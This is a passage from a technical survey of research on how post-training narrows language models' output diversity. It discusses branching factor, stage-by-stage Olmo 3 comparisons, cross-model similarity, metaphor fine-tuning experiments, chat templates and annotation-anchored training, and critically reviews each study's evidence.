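Real training can stop short of the ideal distribution or overshoot it, so we can't use the formulas to calculate how much diversity a particular model has lost. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that developers release before and after post-training. This takes few resources and covers models that people use. But developers often change the data, the method and the starting point together, which makes the effects of each change hard to separate.

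### Token probabilities

The most direct comparison looks at how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at an average step. We can picture text generation as a tree in which each possible token starts a new branch. If H is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over whole outputs of N tokens, then exp(H) is the effective number of outputs. This is a Hill number of order 1 that counts every distinct string as its own kind. A tree that splits evenly into B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints. Setting B^N equal to exp(H) gives the branching factor:

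B = exp(H/N)

Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 12 means about 62 billion effective strings, and a branching factor of 1.2 means about six.

The researchers estimate H from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, because nobody can list every possible output. For short outputs, they calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and average it. For long ones, they save memory by averaging −ln p over the tokens the model sampled, where p is the probability it gave each one. They prove that the two averages converge as the output gets longer, and in their tests about 20 tokens were enough.

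The estimates are still somewhat low because 50 samples miss rare paths with high entropy. The ratio between a base model and its post-trained version is more reliable than either estimate alone. It also avoids a problem with comparing model families, which divide text into tokens differently.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. At the first few positions, the gap was sometimes as large as 12 for the base model against 1.2 for the post-trained model. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

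The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, so the topic can't be the only reason. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again. They conclude that models narrow as they condition on their own earlier text, and that post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper. A fair comparison therefore has to use tokens at the same positions in the output. Otherwise, a model that writes longer answers will look narrower just because more of its tokens come late.

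A low branching factor leaves the sampler few alternatives, which would explain why janus could raise the temperature of text-davinci-002 to 1.4 with little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and top-p from 0.9 to 1. The accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its post-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Post-training made less difference in smaller models. Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 37.0% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 63.0% to 50.5% for its post-trained version.

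They also call the branching factor a strong predictor of how much a model's accuracy varies between samples. Their figures support this only for models of the same size. At temperature 0.6, the Llama 3 70B base model and the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B both have a branching factor of 1.31. With majority voting over 16 samples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.2 points for the 70B base model and 12.9 for the 8B model. The post-trained 70B model has nearly the same branching factor, 1.28, but a standard deviation of only 5.1.

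Gwern's objection to next-token entropy also applies to the branching factor, which counts tokens rather than ideas. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms with almost identical continuations. Its branching factor at that step is 2, although its outputs hardly differ. A model that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has a branching factor close to 1, even if the rare token leads to completely different outputs.

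Even a low branching factor leaves room for variety in a long text. At a factor of 1.2, there are about 83 million effective strings of 100 tokens, which could be many different stories or one story in many wordings.

### A base model with an assistant's words

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers. Whenever it gave even its most likely next token a low probability, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller post-trained model, supplied a single word. Most of these words came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on general requests and more slowly, but still considerably, on exam questions.

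The result shows that a base model can continue an assistant's text with little variety. This fits the view that post-training brings out narrowness already present in the base model, as does Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant's opening words made base models' metaphors less varied. However, the procedure used the smaller model exactly where the base model was least certain, so it removed some variety by design.

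A useful control would take the extra words from a human answer, to test whether an assistant's style matters or any clear opening would have the same effect. The branching factor doesn't measure whether the base model's narrow continuations contain the same ideas as the post-trained model's answers. If they don't, post-training has done more than select a path that already existed in the base model.

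### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Earlier studies differ on which stage of post-training causes most of the loss. Kirk and colleagues found much less within-prompt diversity after RLHF than after SFT. Laura O'Mahony and colleagues, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), traced the loss on creative tasks to the reward step. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work that attributes the loss in story-writing to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT.

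Which training stage reduces diversity more can vary even within one model family. On a story task, Yang and colleagues attribute a 42% drop in branching factor to SFT and a 21% drop to DPO for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures are 15% and 26%. These estimates are rough because the task used only 11 story plots as prompts. In a separate set of released models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a common RLHF algorithm.

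Karouzos and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines of post-training:

- **Think** models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data are reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT data come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
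- **RL-Zero** models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and conversations about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing the answers. Their four measures were a count of distinct n-grams adjusted for length, the mean distance between sentence embeddings, a contradiction score and the Vendi score.

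The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think had lost most of its diversity before any training on preferences or rewards, so RLHF isn't necessary for severe narrowing. DPO removed 37% of the diversity that remained after SFT in Instruct, compared with about 11% in Think.

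The averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base value, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The size of the loss also depends on the scale. Average embedding distance fell by 62%, while the average Vendi score, computed from the same embeddings, fell by 47%, from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. Converting the average distances to effective numbers of order 2 gives roughly 1.43 before post-training and 1.13 after, a loss of 21%. Embedding distance can fall to zero, but an effective number can't fall below one, so the same change appears as a smaller percentage loss when the effective number starts low.

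The shared sampling temperature of 0.6 doesn't explain the loss. It lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% compared with the recommended settings, so the comparison probably understates how varied the base model normally is.

### Data, method and starting point

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data determine where the loss occurs, since Think and Instruct use the same sequence of methods. They recommend drawing SFT data from many sources rather than from one or two teacher models. This is plausible because two related teachers are likely to write similar answers for the model to copy.

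However, the comparison isn't a randomized experiment. Olmo's developers started Instruct from the Think model after its SFT stage rather than from the base model, so Instruct's 38% loss at SFT combines the effects of two rounds. The first removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored 24 percentage points. SFT on new data can evidently raise diversity as well as lower it, but we can't tell how much diversity would have remained if the developers had trained the base model directly on the Instruct data. The two lines also use different preference data at the DPO stage.

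RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning would preserve as much diversity if it improved the model as much as the full sequence did. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and the final Think model 93%. On stories, a judging model preferred RL-Zero's output to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero may have preserved diversity because it barely changed the model's behaviour.

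Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers less diverse. They started each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights rather than in the format.

Their figures for summaries contradict the first part of this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. On two sets of news summaries, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also got much worse, so some of this variety may be failed attempts. Diversity changed little on most other tasks, which supports their conclusion there.

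### More varied wording, more similar stories

On story-writing, the wording score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, the judging model, chose the Think model's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were better.

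In both the Think and Instruct lines, the wording score rose on ten tasks and fell on five: school mathematics, algebra, two programming tasks and one set of news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues' description of the collapse as semantic rather than lexical therefore doesn't hold for every task.

Some of the rise on stories may also come from less repetition within each story rather than more variety between answers. The wording score counts distinct n-grams across all 16 answers pooled together, so a base model that repeats a sentence within one long story gets a lower score. If post-training stops this repetition, the score rises even if the answers are just as similar to one another as before.

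The contradiction score is computed on the same outputs, using a model that predicts whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the answers entail each other, 1 is neutral, and anything higher means they contradict each other more than they agree. In conversations about contested values, the final Think model kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance, but its contradiction score fell only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.04, while the Instruct model's score fell to 0.95.

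Embeddings often place opposite claims close together, so the Think model may still take different positions in very similar language. It may also just be inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't distinguish these possibilities. The judging model compares sentences by their position in each answer, which adds more noise when two answers have different structures.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

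Karouzos and colleagues compared diversity among all answers with diversity among only the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. If post-training only removed errors, embedding distance should fall among all answers but stay the same among the correct ones. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost diversity isn't due to error removal.

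The table shows this calculation for the final Instruct model. Two of the tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, require writing short Python programs. IFEval consists of requests with checkable rules, such as a word limit.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the loss remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
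| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The final Think model's shares are slightly higher on the first five tasks, ranging from 65% to 95%. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP, it attributes only 38% of the loss to genuine narrowing, which is hard to reconcile with the 62% and 65% from the final checkpoints. The researchers may have swapped the shares for narrowing and error removal, since error removal accounts for the remaining 38% in Instruct.

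A separate measure suggests that the narrowing on MBPP is real. It compares the grammatical structure of correct programs, so differences in comments or variable names should affect it less. The average distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think.

The effect of removing incorrect answers depends on what counts as correct. An IFEval answer is correct if it follows the stated rules, whatever it says. Removing incorrect answers therefore does little to limit the content, so it is unsurprising that most of the loss remains. In mathematics, correct answers share a final result, so any remaining variety must come from the method, the explanation or the wording. Embedding distance doesn't separate these, so a model that has learned one standard layout for its solutions could score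 lower even if it still uses several methods.

The HumanEval result is the weakest. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) at least once in 16 attempts. Its diversity among correct answers comes from those problems, presumably among the easiest, whereas Instruct's figure covers nearly the whole benchmark. A prompt needs at least two correct answers to count, so the same mismatch affects the other tasks to a lesser degree. A better comparison would use only the prompts that both models can solve.

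With those reservations, the results support both sides of the dispute over error removal. Removing errors accounts for a substantial part of the loss in mathematics and programming, and perhaps nearly all of it on HumanEval. But on most of these tasks, correct answers also became more alike. Ideal training with right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty would not make correct answers more alike, so the cause must be the training examples, the preferences or a departure from the ideal. The method doesn't work for stories and contested questions, where the measured losses were among the largest.

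### Majority voting

Narrowing also affects how much a user gains from sampling a model repeatedly. Majority voting samples several answers to a problem and keeps the most common final result. With 16 samples on GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of variety among Think's correct answers, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. They also compare an RL-Zero model with Think without its reasoning, each of which was right about 49% of the time on algebra. The RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting and the other model gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied.

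This comparison avoids the ceiling, but variety among correct answers probably doesn't explain why voting helps. Voting counts only final results, so ten correct solutions by ten methods count the same as ten copies of one solution. It helps when a model's results on a problem vary but the right one is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose one model is right 49% of the time on every problem and scatters its errors widely, while another is always right on 49% of problems and always wrong on the rest. They start with the same accuracy, but voting makes the first model's nearly perfect and leaves the second's unchanged. More varied explanations may accompany this variation in results without causing the gain.

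Voting can also make answers worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%. If a model's most common answer is a misconception, voting selects it more often.

### Similarity between different models

Switching assistants gives a user more variety only if the assistants answer differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities ranging from 0.71 to 0.82.

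Some answers matched word for word. Two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Models from different companies also shared long phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an iPhone case advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

How striking these similarities are depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though they note that this isn't a matched comparison. Such pairs usually answer requests on different topics.

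In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer baseline by measuring the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the main idea of each answer. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers expressed different ideas but shared a topic, a language and an assistant's style.

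An effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the original answer pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original project, they found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%. The models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two common ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

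Neither paper can attribute this to post-training, because neither compares the models with their base versions. Rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models could agree because they learned from similar writing. A comparison with human answers would help, but Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot after they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest shared training data and contamination with other models' output as possible causes.

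### What released checkpoints can show about causes

Comparing checkpoints can show when a particular model's diversity changed. It can also disprove claims that a training stage always reduces diversity or never does. Think lost 62% of its diversity during SFT, but the next round of SFT partly reversed the loss. DPO and reinforcement learning raised diversity on some tasks and lowered it on others.

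Knowing which stage caused a loss doesn't explain it, because each stage combines a training objective, a dataset and the model left by the previous stage. Think may have lost little at DPO because the preference data were mild or because SFT had left little to lose. Researchers would have to run the same DPO training from several starting points to distinguish these explanations. To test the advice about varied SFT data, they would have to train copies of one base model on the same prompts and vary only who wrote the answers. Repeated runs would also show how much the result varies by chance. The Olmo comparison has 15 tasks, but they all measure the same few training runs from one base model.

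Diversity scores are also weak evidence of whether post-training creates narrowness or brings out narrowness already in the base model, because they don't identify which kinds of answer remain. Even if the post-trained model's most frequent answers were already common in the base model, researchers would have to vary the training to find out why it kept those answers rather than others.

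## Experiments on whether post-training creates the narrowing or brings it out

When a post-trained model gives less varied answers than its base model, it is hard to tell whether post-training created the narrowing or brought it out. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by shared word pairs. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question and the post-trained version 3.6. The paper concludes that alignment, not pretraining, causes the loss. But the figures would be the same if the base model already favoured one answer when writing as an assistant and others when writing as a novelist or a forum user, and post-training trained it to write only as an assistant.

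When a model stops giving an answer after post-training, the answer might be erased, so that the model would have to be taught it again. It might instead be suppressed, so that the model can still produce it but rarely does. Or the usual prompt might not elicit it. To separate these explanations, researchers have changed the training data, the prompt or the weights, and checked which answers come back.

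### Teaching only the format of a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues first looked for the stage at which answers become alike. They gave 100 open-ended requests to Olmo 3 and to Tülu 3, an open set of assistants built on Llama 3.1, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the average embedding similarity of the answers was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after RLVR. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, it was 0.71, 0.80 and 0.81.

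They conclude that answers have largely converged by the end of SFT and that later stages add little. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3, where DPO removed about a third of the distance left after SFT. A similarity of 0.71 is also close to the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

These figures don't include the base models, so Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen answers that contains no metaphor requests. They added 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]", none of which used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images under study. Then they sampled 100 metaphors for each test topic.

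The model clearly favoured certain images for most topics, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. Neither image was in the training data, so Fortier and colleagues argue that the preferences came from pretraining and that learning the format only revealed them. This inference is reasonable for which images the model favoured, but weaker for how strongly it favoured them, because Claude wrote the 30 metaphors and training on one assistant's style could itself have made the model more predictable.

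Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When they added the model's existing favourite, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When they added its sixth most common image, that image's share was only 1% to 12%. When they added a comparison to food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the model never used the food image.

Most of these runs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Full fine-tuning gave similar results:

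| Topic | Favourite after format training | After one more example of the favourite | After one food example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | photograph, 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | shadow, 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | map, 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | seed, 30% | 60% | 26% |

The last column shows that the food examples had an effect, even though no sample mentioned food. The photograph's share fell by 47 points and the river's by 18. With 100 samples per topic, the drops of 4 points could easily be chance, but the fall for nostalgia could not. One odd example apparently made the model less conventional, although the model did not copy the odd image.

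### Five to seven repeats

Fortier and colleagues summarise these results by saying that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up contradicts the claim that fine-tuning can't introduce convergence, since five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, at most about 0.7% of the dataset, were enough to teach it.

Single examples may also have had an effect that the zero count missed. If one example had raised the sandwich's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no sandwiches in 100 samples. Top-p sampling at 0.9 could also have hidden a newly learned image.

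On the other hand, "one example" is a stronger treatment than it sounds. The tested model made 14 passes through the data, so it was trained on the single sandwich example 14 times, or nearly 100 times when the data contained seven copies. A commercial developer with millions of examples might make only one or two passes. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of exposures or the share of the data matters more.

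Fortier and colleagues reply that even one example is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their post-training data. A model can indeed favour the river metaphor without seeing a river in fine-tuning, so copying can't explain every favourite, but this doesn't show that a favourite has to exist before fine-tuning. The experiment also covers only five topics, one kind of task and one base model, and it tested repeated examples only on the time metaphor.

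### Base models with an assistant's opening words

If the preferences come from pretraining, they should be detectable in a base model, before any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. One was just the opening of a metaphor, one put three example metaphors first, and one began with "Sure! Happy to help."

The bare prompt gave the most varied images. With the assistant's greeting, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of samples, and Olmo's and Qwen's compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The other four topics had less dominant images, with the most common appearing in 16% to 56% of samples. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a base model's continuations varied less when a small assistant supplied a few words of its answer.

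The example metaphors mattered as much as the greeting. In a further test on metaphors for time, the base model compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of samples when the prompt contained three well-known comparisons (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm). With three less conventional ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), that share fell to 29%, and the remaining samples used 26 other images. Examples about nature shifted the answers towards seeds, mist and fog. A base model therefore has many narrow distributions and some broad ones, and the prompt determines which one a researcher sees.

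Which image a model favours is therefore more informative than how often it uses that image. Given the greeting, Llama's base model most often used a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After format training, the favourites were a photograph, a map and a compass (or a seed, with full fine-tuning). Only the river and the shadow stayed the same. The top image's average share was about 44% in the base model and 43% after full fine-tuning, so the two models were about equally concentrated.

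Olmo 3 shows the same kind of change. Its base model tended to compare time to a thief, but Fortier and colleagues print sample answers from its SFT, DPO and final versions, and these all compare time to a river. Here post-training did more than reveal the base model's default under an assistant's greeting. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models hold several competing associations, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

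*The One-Word Census* (2026) points out that models now train on web text increasingly written by other models. A recent base model that converges after "Sure! Happy to help" may therefore have learned to do so from the output of earlier assistants rather than from human writing. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Running the same prompts on a base model from before ChatGPT would help to show how much of the convergence comes from earlier assistants' output.

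### Habits that base models don't predict

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) makes the idea of competing associations testable. It proposes that SFT settles on a "seed", a distribution that the base model already produces after some opening text, and that preference training then concentrates probability on the seed's peaks. On several random-choice tasks, the distance between the model's answers and the seed fell sharply at the SFT stage. A seed found in one model family could also be used to predict the distribution that another family would move towards during SFT.

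The researchers searched for seeds by trying 100 openings and keeping the best match, so some resemblance was likely even if the account is wrong. For random colour names and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings recovered a seed. Another opening might, but the account would be very hard to refute if researchers could keep searching indefinitely.

Number choice gives clearer evidence that post-training does more than bring out tendencies the base model already has. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 pairs of base and post-trained models that had to pick an integer. The base models already picked the endpoints of the range less often than other numbers, and after post-training they almost never picked them. But models avoided round numbers only after post-training. Post-trained models also differed in which numbers they favoured, and these favourites couldn't be predicted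 from their base versions. janus's early observation about 97 and 42 therefore seems to hold more widely.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five wordings of a prompt that asked for a story and gave no other details. At least one of 11 words, such as "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno also counted these words in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. "Elias" appeared about 4 times per million words in the pretraining fiction, 53 times in the post-training fiction and 2,428 times in the generated stories.

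Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The proportion was 3% in the SFT data, 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and so towards harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers.

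Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Many of the training stories are fan fiction, written for requests that already name a character, so Elias could appear in far more than 4% of the answers to a bare "write a story". Counting only those answers would test this. Giving Olmo 3's base model the same request after an assistant's greeting would show whether it already tended to use the name before post-training. Either way, a word's overall frequency in the training data does not reliably predict how often the model will use it.

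### Narrow data and narrow output

Jacob Springer and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that the post-training data cause much of the loss. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judging model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including location, genre and main character. The diversity score is the Shannon entropy of the labels, averaged over the attributes.

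Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among post-trained models. Asking the post-trained models to brainstorm first, or to write up to 32 stories in one conversation, raised diversity but did not close the gap. In separate training runs, the models that fitted held-out post-training data most closely were the least diverse. Springer and colleagues infer that larger models narrow more because they learn the limited range of the post-training data better.

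Their most direct test varied the range of the training data. They used SimpleStories, a synthetic collection with labelled topics, to build training sets of about 200,000 stories split evenly across 5, 14 or 48 topics. Three other sets covered 8, 12 or 23 types of narrator. A 2.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on fewer topics or types of narrator wrote stories with fewer of them. The training sets were the same size, so the range of the data must have made the difference.

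This result agrees with the mathematics of SFT. It also fills the main gap in Fortier and colleagues' work, since they added only individual examples and say they did not test shifts in the whole dataset.

### Separating what a model says from how it says it

Springer and colleagues' remedy starts from a factorization. Let z be the content of an answer, such as its topic, setting and characters, and let y be the text itself. A post-trained model's answers to a prompt x then have the distribution

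P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over all z

R is the choice of what to say, and Q is the way of saying it. Developers want post-training to improve Q, so that answers are clear and follow instructions. But SFT fits R and Q at once, so it also replaces the base model's wide R with the narrower R in its training examples. The ideal model would combine the base model's R with the post-trained Q.

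Suppose a base model sets its stories equally often in a port, a desert, a city and a forest, but writes them badly. The SFT examples are well written, and nine in ten take place in a port. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write well, but also to set most of its stories in a port. The combined distribution would give good stories in all four settings.

Ordinary models have no separate place where they choose z, so Springer and colleagues create one. Annotation-anchored training has three steps:

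1. In pretraining, a second model labels each passage with short tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. In SFT, each answer also has tags in front of it. The model reads them, but the loss leaves them out, so training doesn't directly teach the model which tags to choose.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

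The second step protects the choice of tags only indirectly. The same parameters predict both tags and text, so training on the text could still shift that choice.

Springer and colleagues tested the method on three models that they pretrained themselves, with Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 examples for SFT. On the story task, diversity changed as follows:

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of gap closed |
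|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The 85% figure is thus the best of three, and it is a share of the gap in entropy. Converting the scores to effective numbers of labels lowers it to between 72% and 76%, depending on the unit of entropy. When GPT-5.4 labelled the stories from the largest models, the anchored model's lead was 0.71 instead of 1.42. We can't recalculate the share of the gap with this judge because there is no GPT-5.4 score for the base model.

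The anchored models did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard tests. At 2.5 billion parameters, they averaged 62.3% on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary models. But some of the added variety may be of little use. One of the two anchored stories printed in the paper moves from soaring crime to "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field" in a single sentence.

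In one ablation, the anchored models answered without first writing tags, and their diversity fell to between 6.3 and 7.0, about the same as with ordinary SFT. The same weights could therefore produce varied or repetitive stories, depending on whether the model chose its content in a separate step. In these models at least, the variety survived SFT but was missing when they answered directly.

A second ablation applied the new SFT method to a model pretrained without tags. At 1 billion parameters, the model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone can't recover the anchoring. This conclusion applies to their method, since a model that has never seen tags has no varied distribution of tags to preserve.

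### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed layout of special markers and role labels that surrounds a user's request. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the template alone triggers narrow answers. They gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template, across nine tasks, including stories, everyday questions and book recommendations. The answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38.

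Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even plain labels for the user and assistant reduced it. Telling the model to be creative while keeping the template usually recovered only part of the lost diversity. Raising the temperature also increased diversity less with the template than without it.

Since the weights don't change, training can't have erased the variety that returns. But some of it may come from a failure to do the task. Yun and colleagues examined this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on Tülu 3's SFT data. The table averages their embedding distances over the six tasks that used them, and adds accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (checkable rules):

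| Training and prompt | Average distance | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template in training only | 0.52 | 24% | 16% |
| No template in either | 0.51 | 44% | 31% |
| Base model | not reported | 26% | 18% |

The model trained on templates scored slightly below the base model on both tests when it was run without its template. Removing the template seems to have returned it to roughly base behaviour, with more variety and weaker instruction-following. Yun and colleagues also found that the best of 32 answers, chosen by a reward model, was better with the template.

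The model in the third row was never given a template, yet it followed instructions just as well and kept most of the extra variety, so learning to follow instructions doesn't require all of the narrowing. On two of the three story tasks, though, most of this advantage disappeared. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the total loss the template explains, because Yun and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity.

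### Whether long answers keep the base model's content

A single answer may also now contain the variety that was once spread across several. Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett examined this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 484 questions that invite more than one answer. Most were controversial yes-or-no questions, on which the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's averaged 412.

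GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content a chat answer covered. The base answers with the most uncovered content tended to be the least helpful. On the yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment removed little useful information and combined the rest into longer answers.

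This is good evidence against erasure for questions of that type. It doesn't carry over easily to stories or metaphors, where a user wants one good answer and a different one next time. Someone who wants the strongest case for "no" may also get less from ten answers that each cover both sides than from ten that disagree. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which would have hidden many of the base model's rarer ideas, and the models date from 2023.

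Lake and colleagues also tested whether a base model can reproduce an aligned chat model's answers. They gave the base model three example questions with the chat model's answers, plus a new question and a summary of the chat model's answer to it. On everyday questions, the closest of the base model's five answers shared 33% of its words with the chat answer, while two chat answers shared 34% with each other on average.

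So the base model can write such an answer. But the summary supplied the content, and comparing the best of five with an average favours the base model. In Springer and colleagues' terms, the test shows that prompting can reproduce much of the assistant's way of saying things (Q), but it gives little evidence about whether the base model would have chosen the same content (R).

### Restoring variety with preference training

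If post-training only suppresses other answers, a little more training should bring them back. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tried this in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, using a method called ReDiPO. For each of about 5,500 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its post-trained version. They had the post-trained model rewrite the base answers in its own style while keeping their content, and they filtered out unsafe and low-quality ones.

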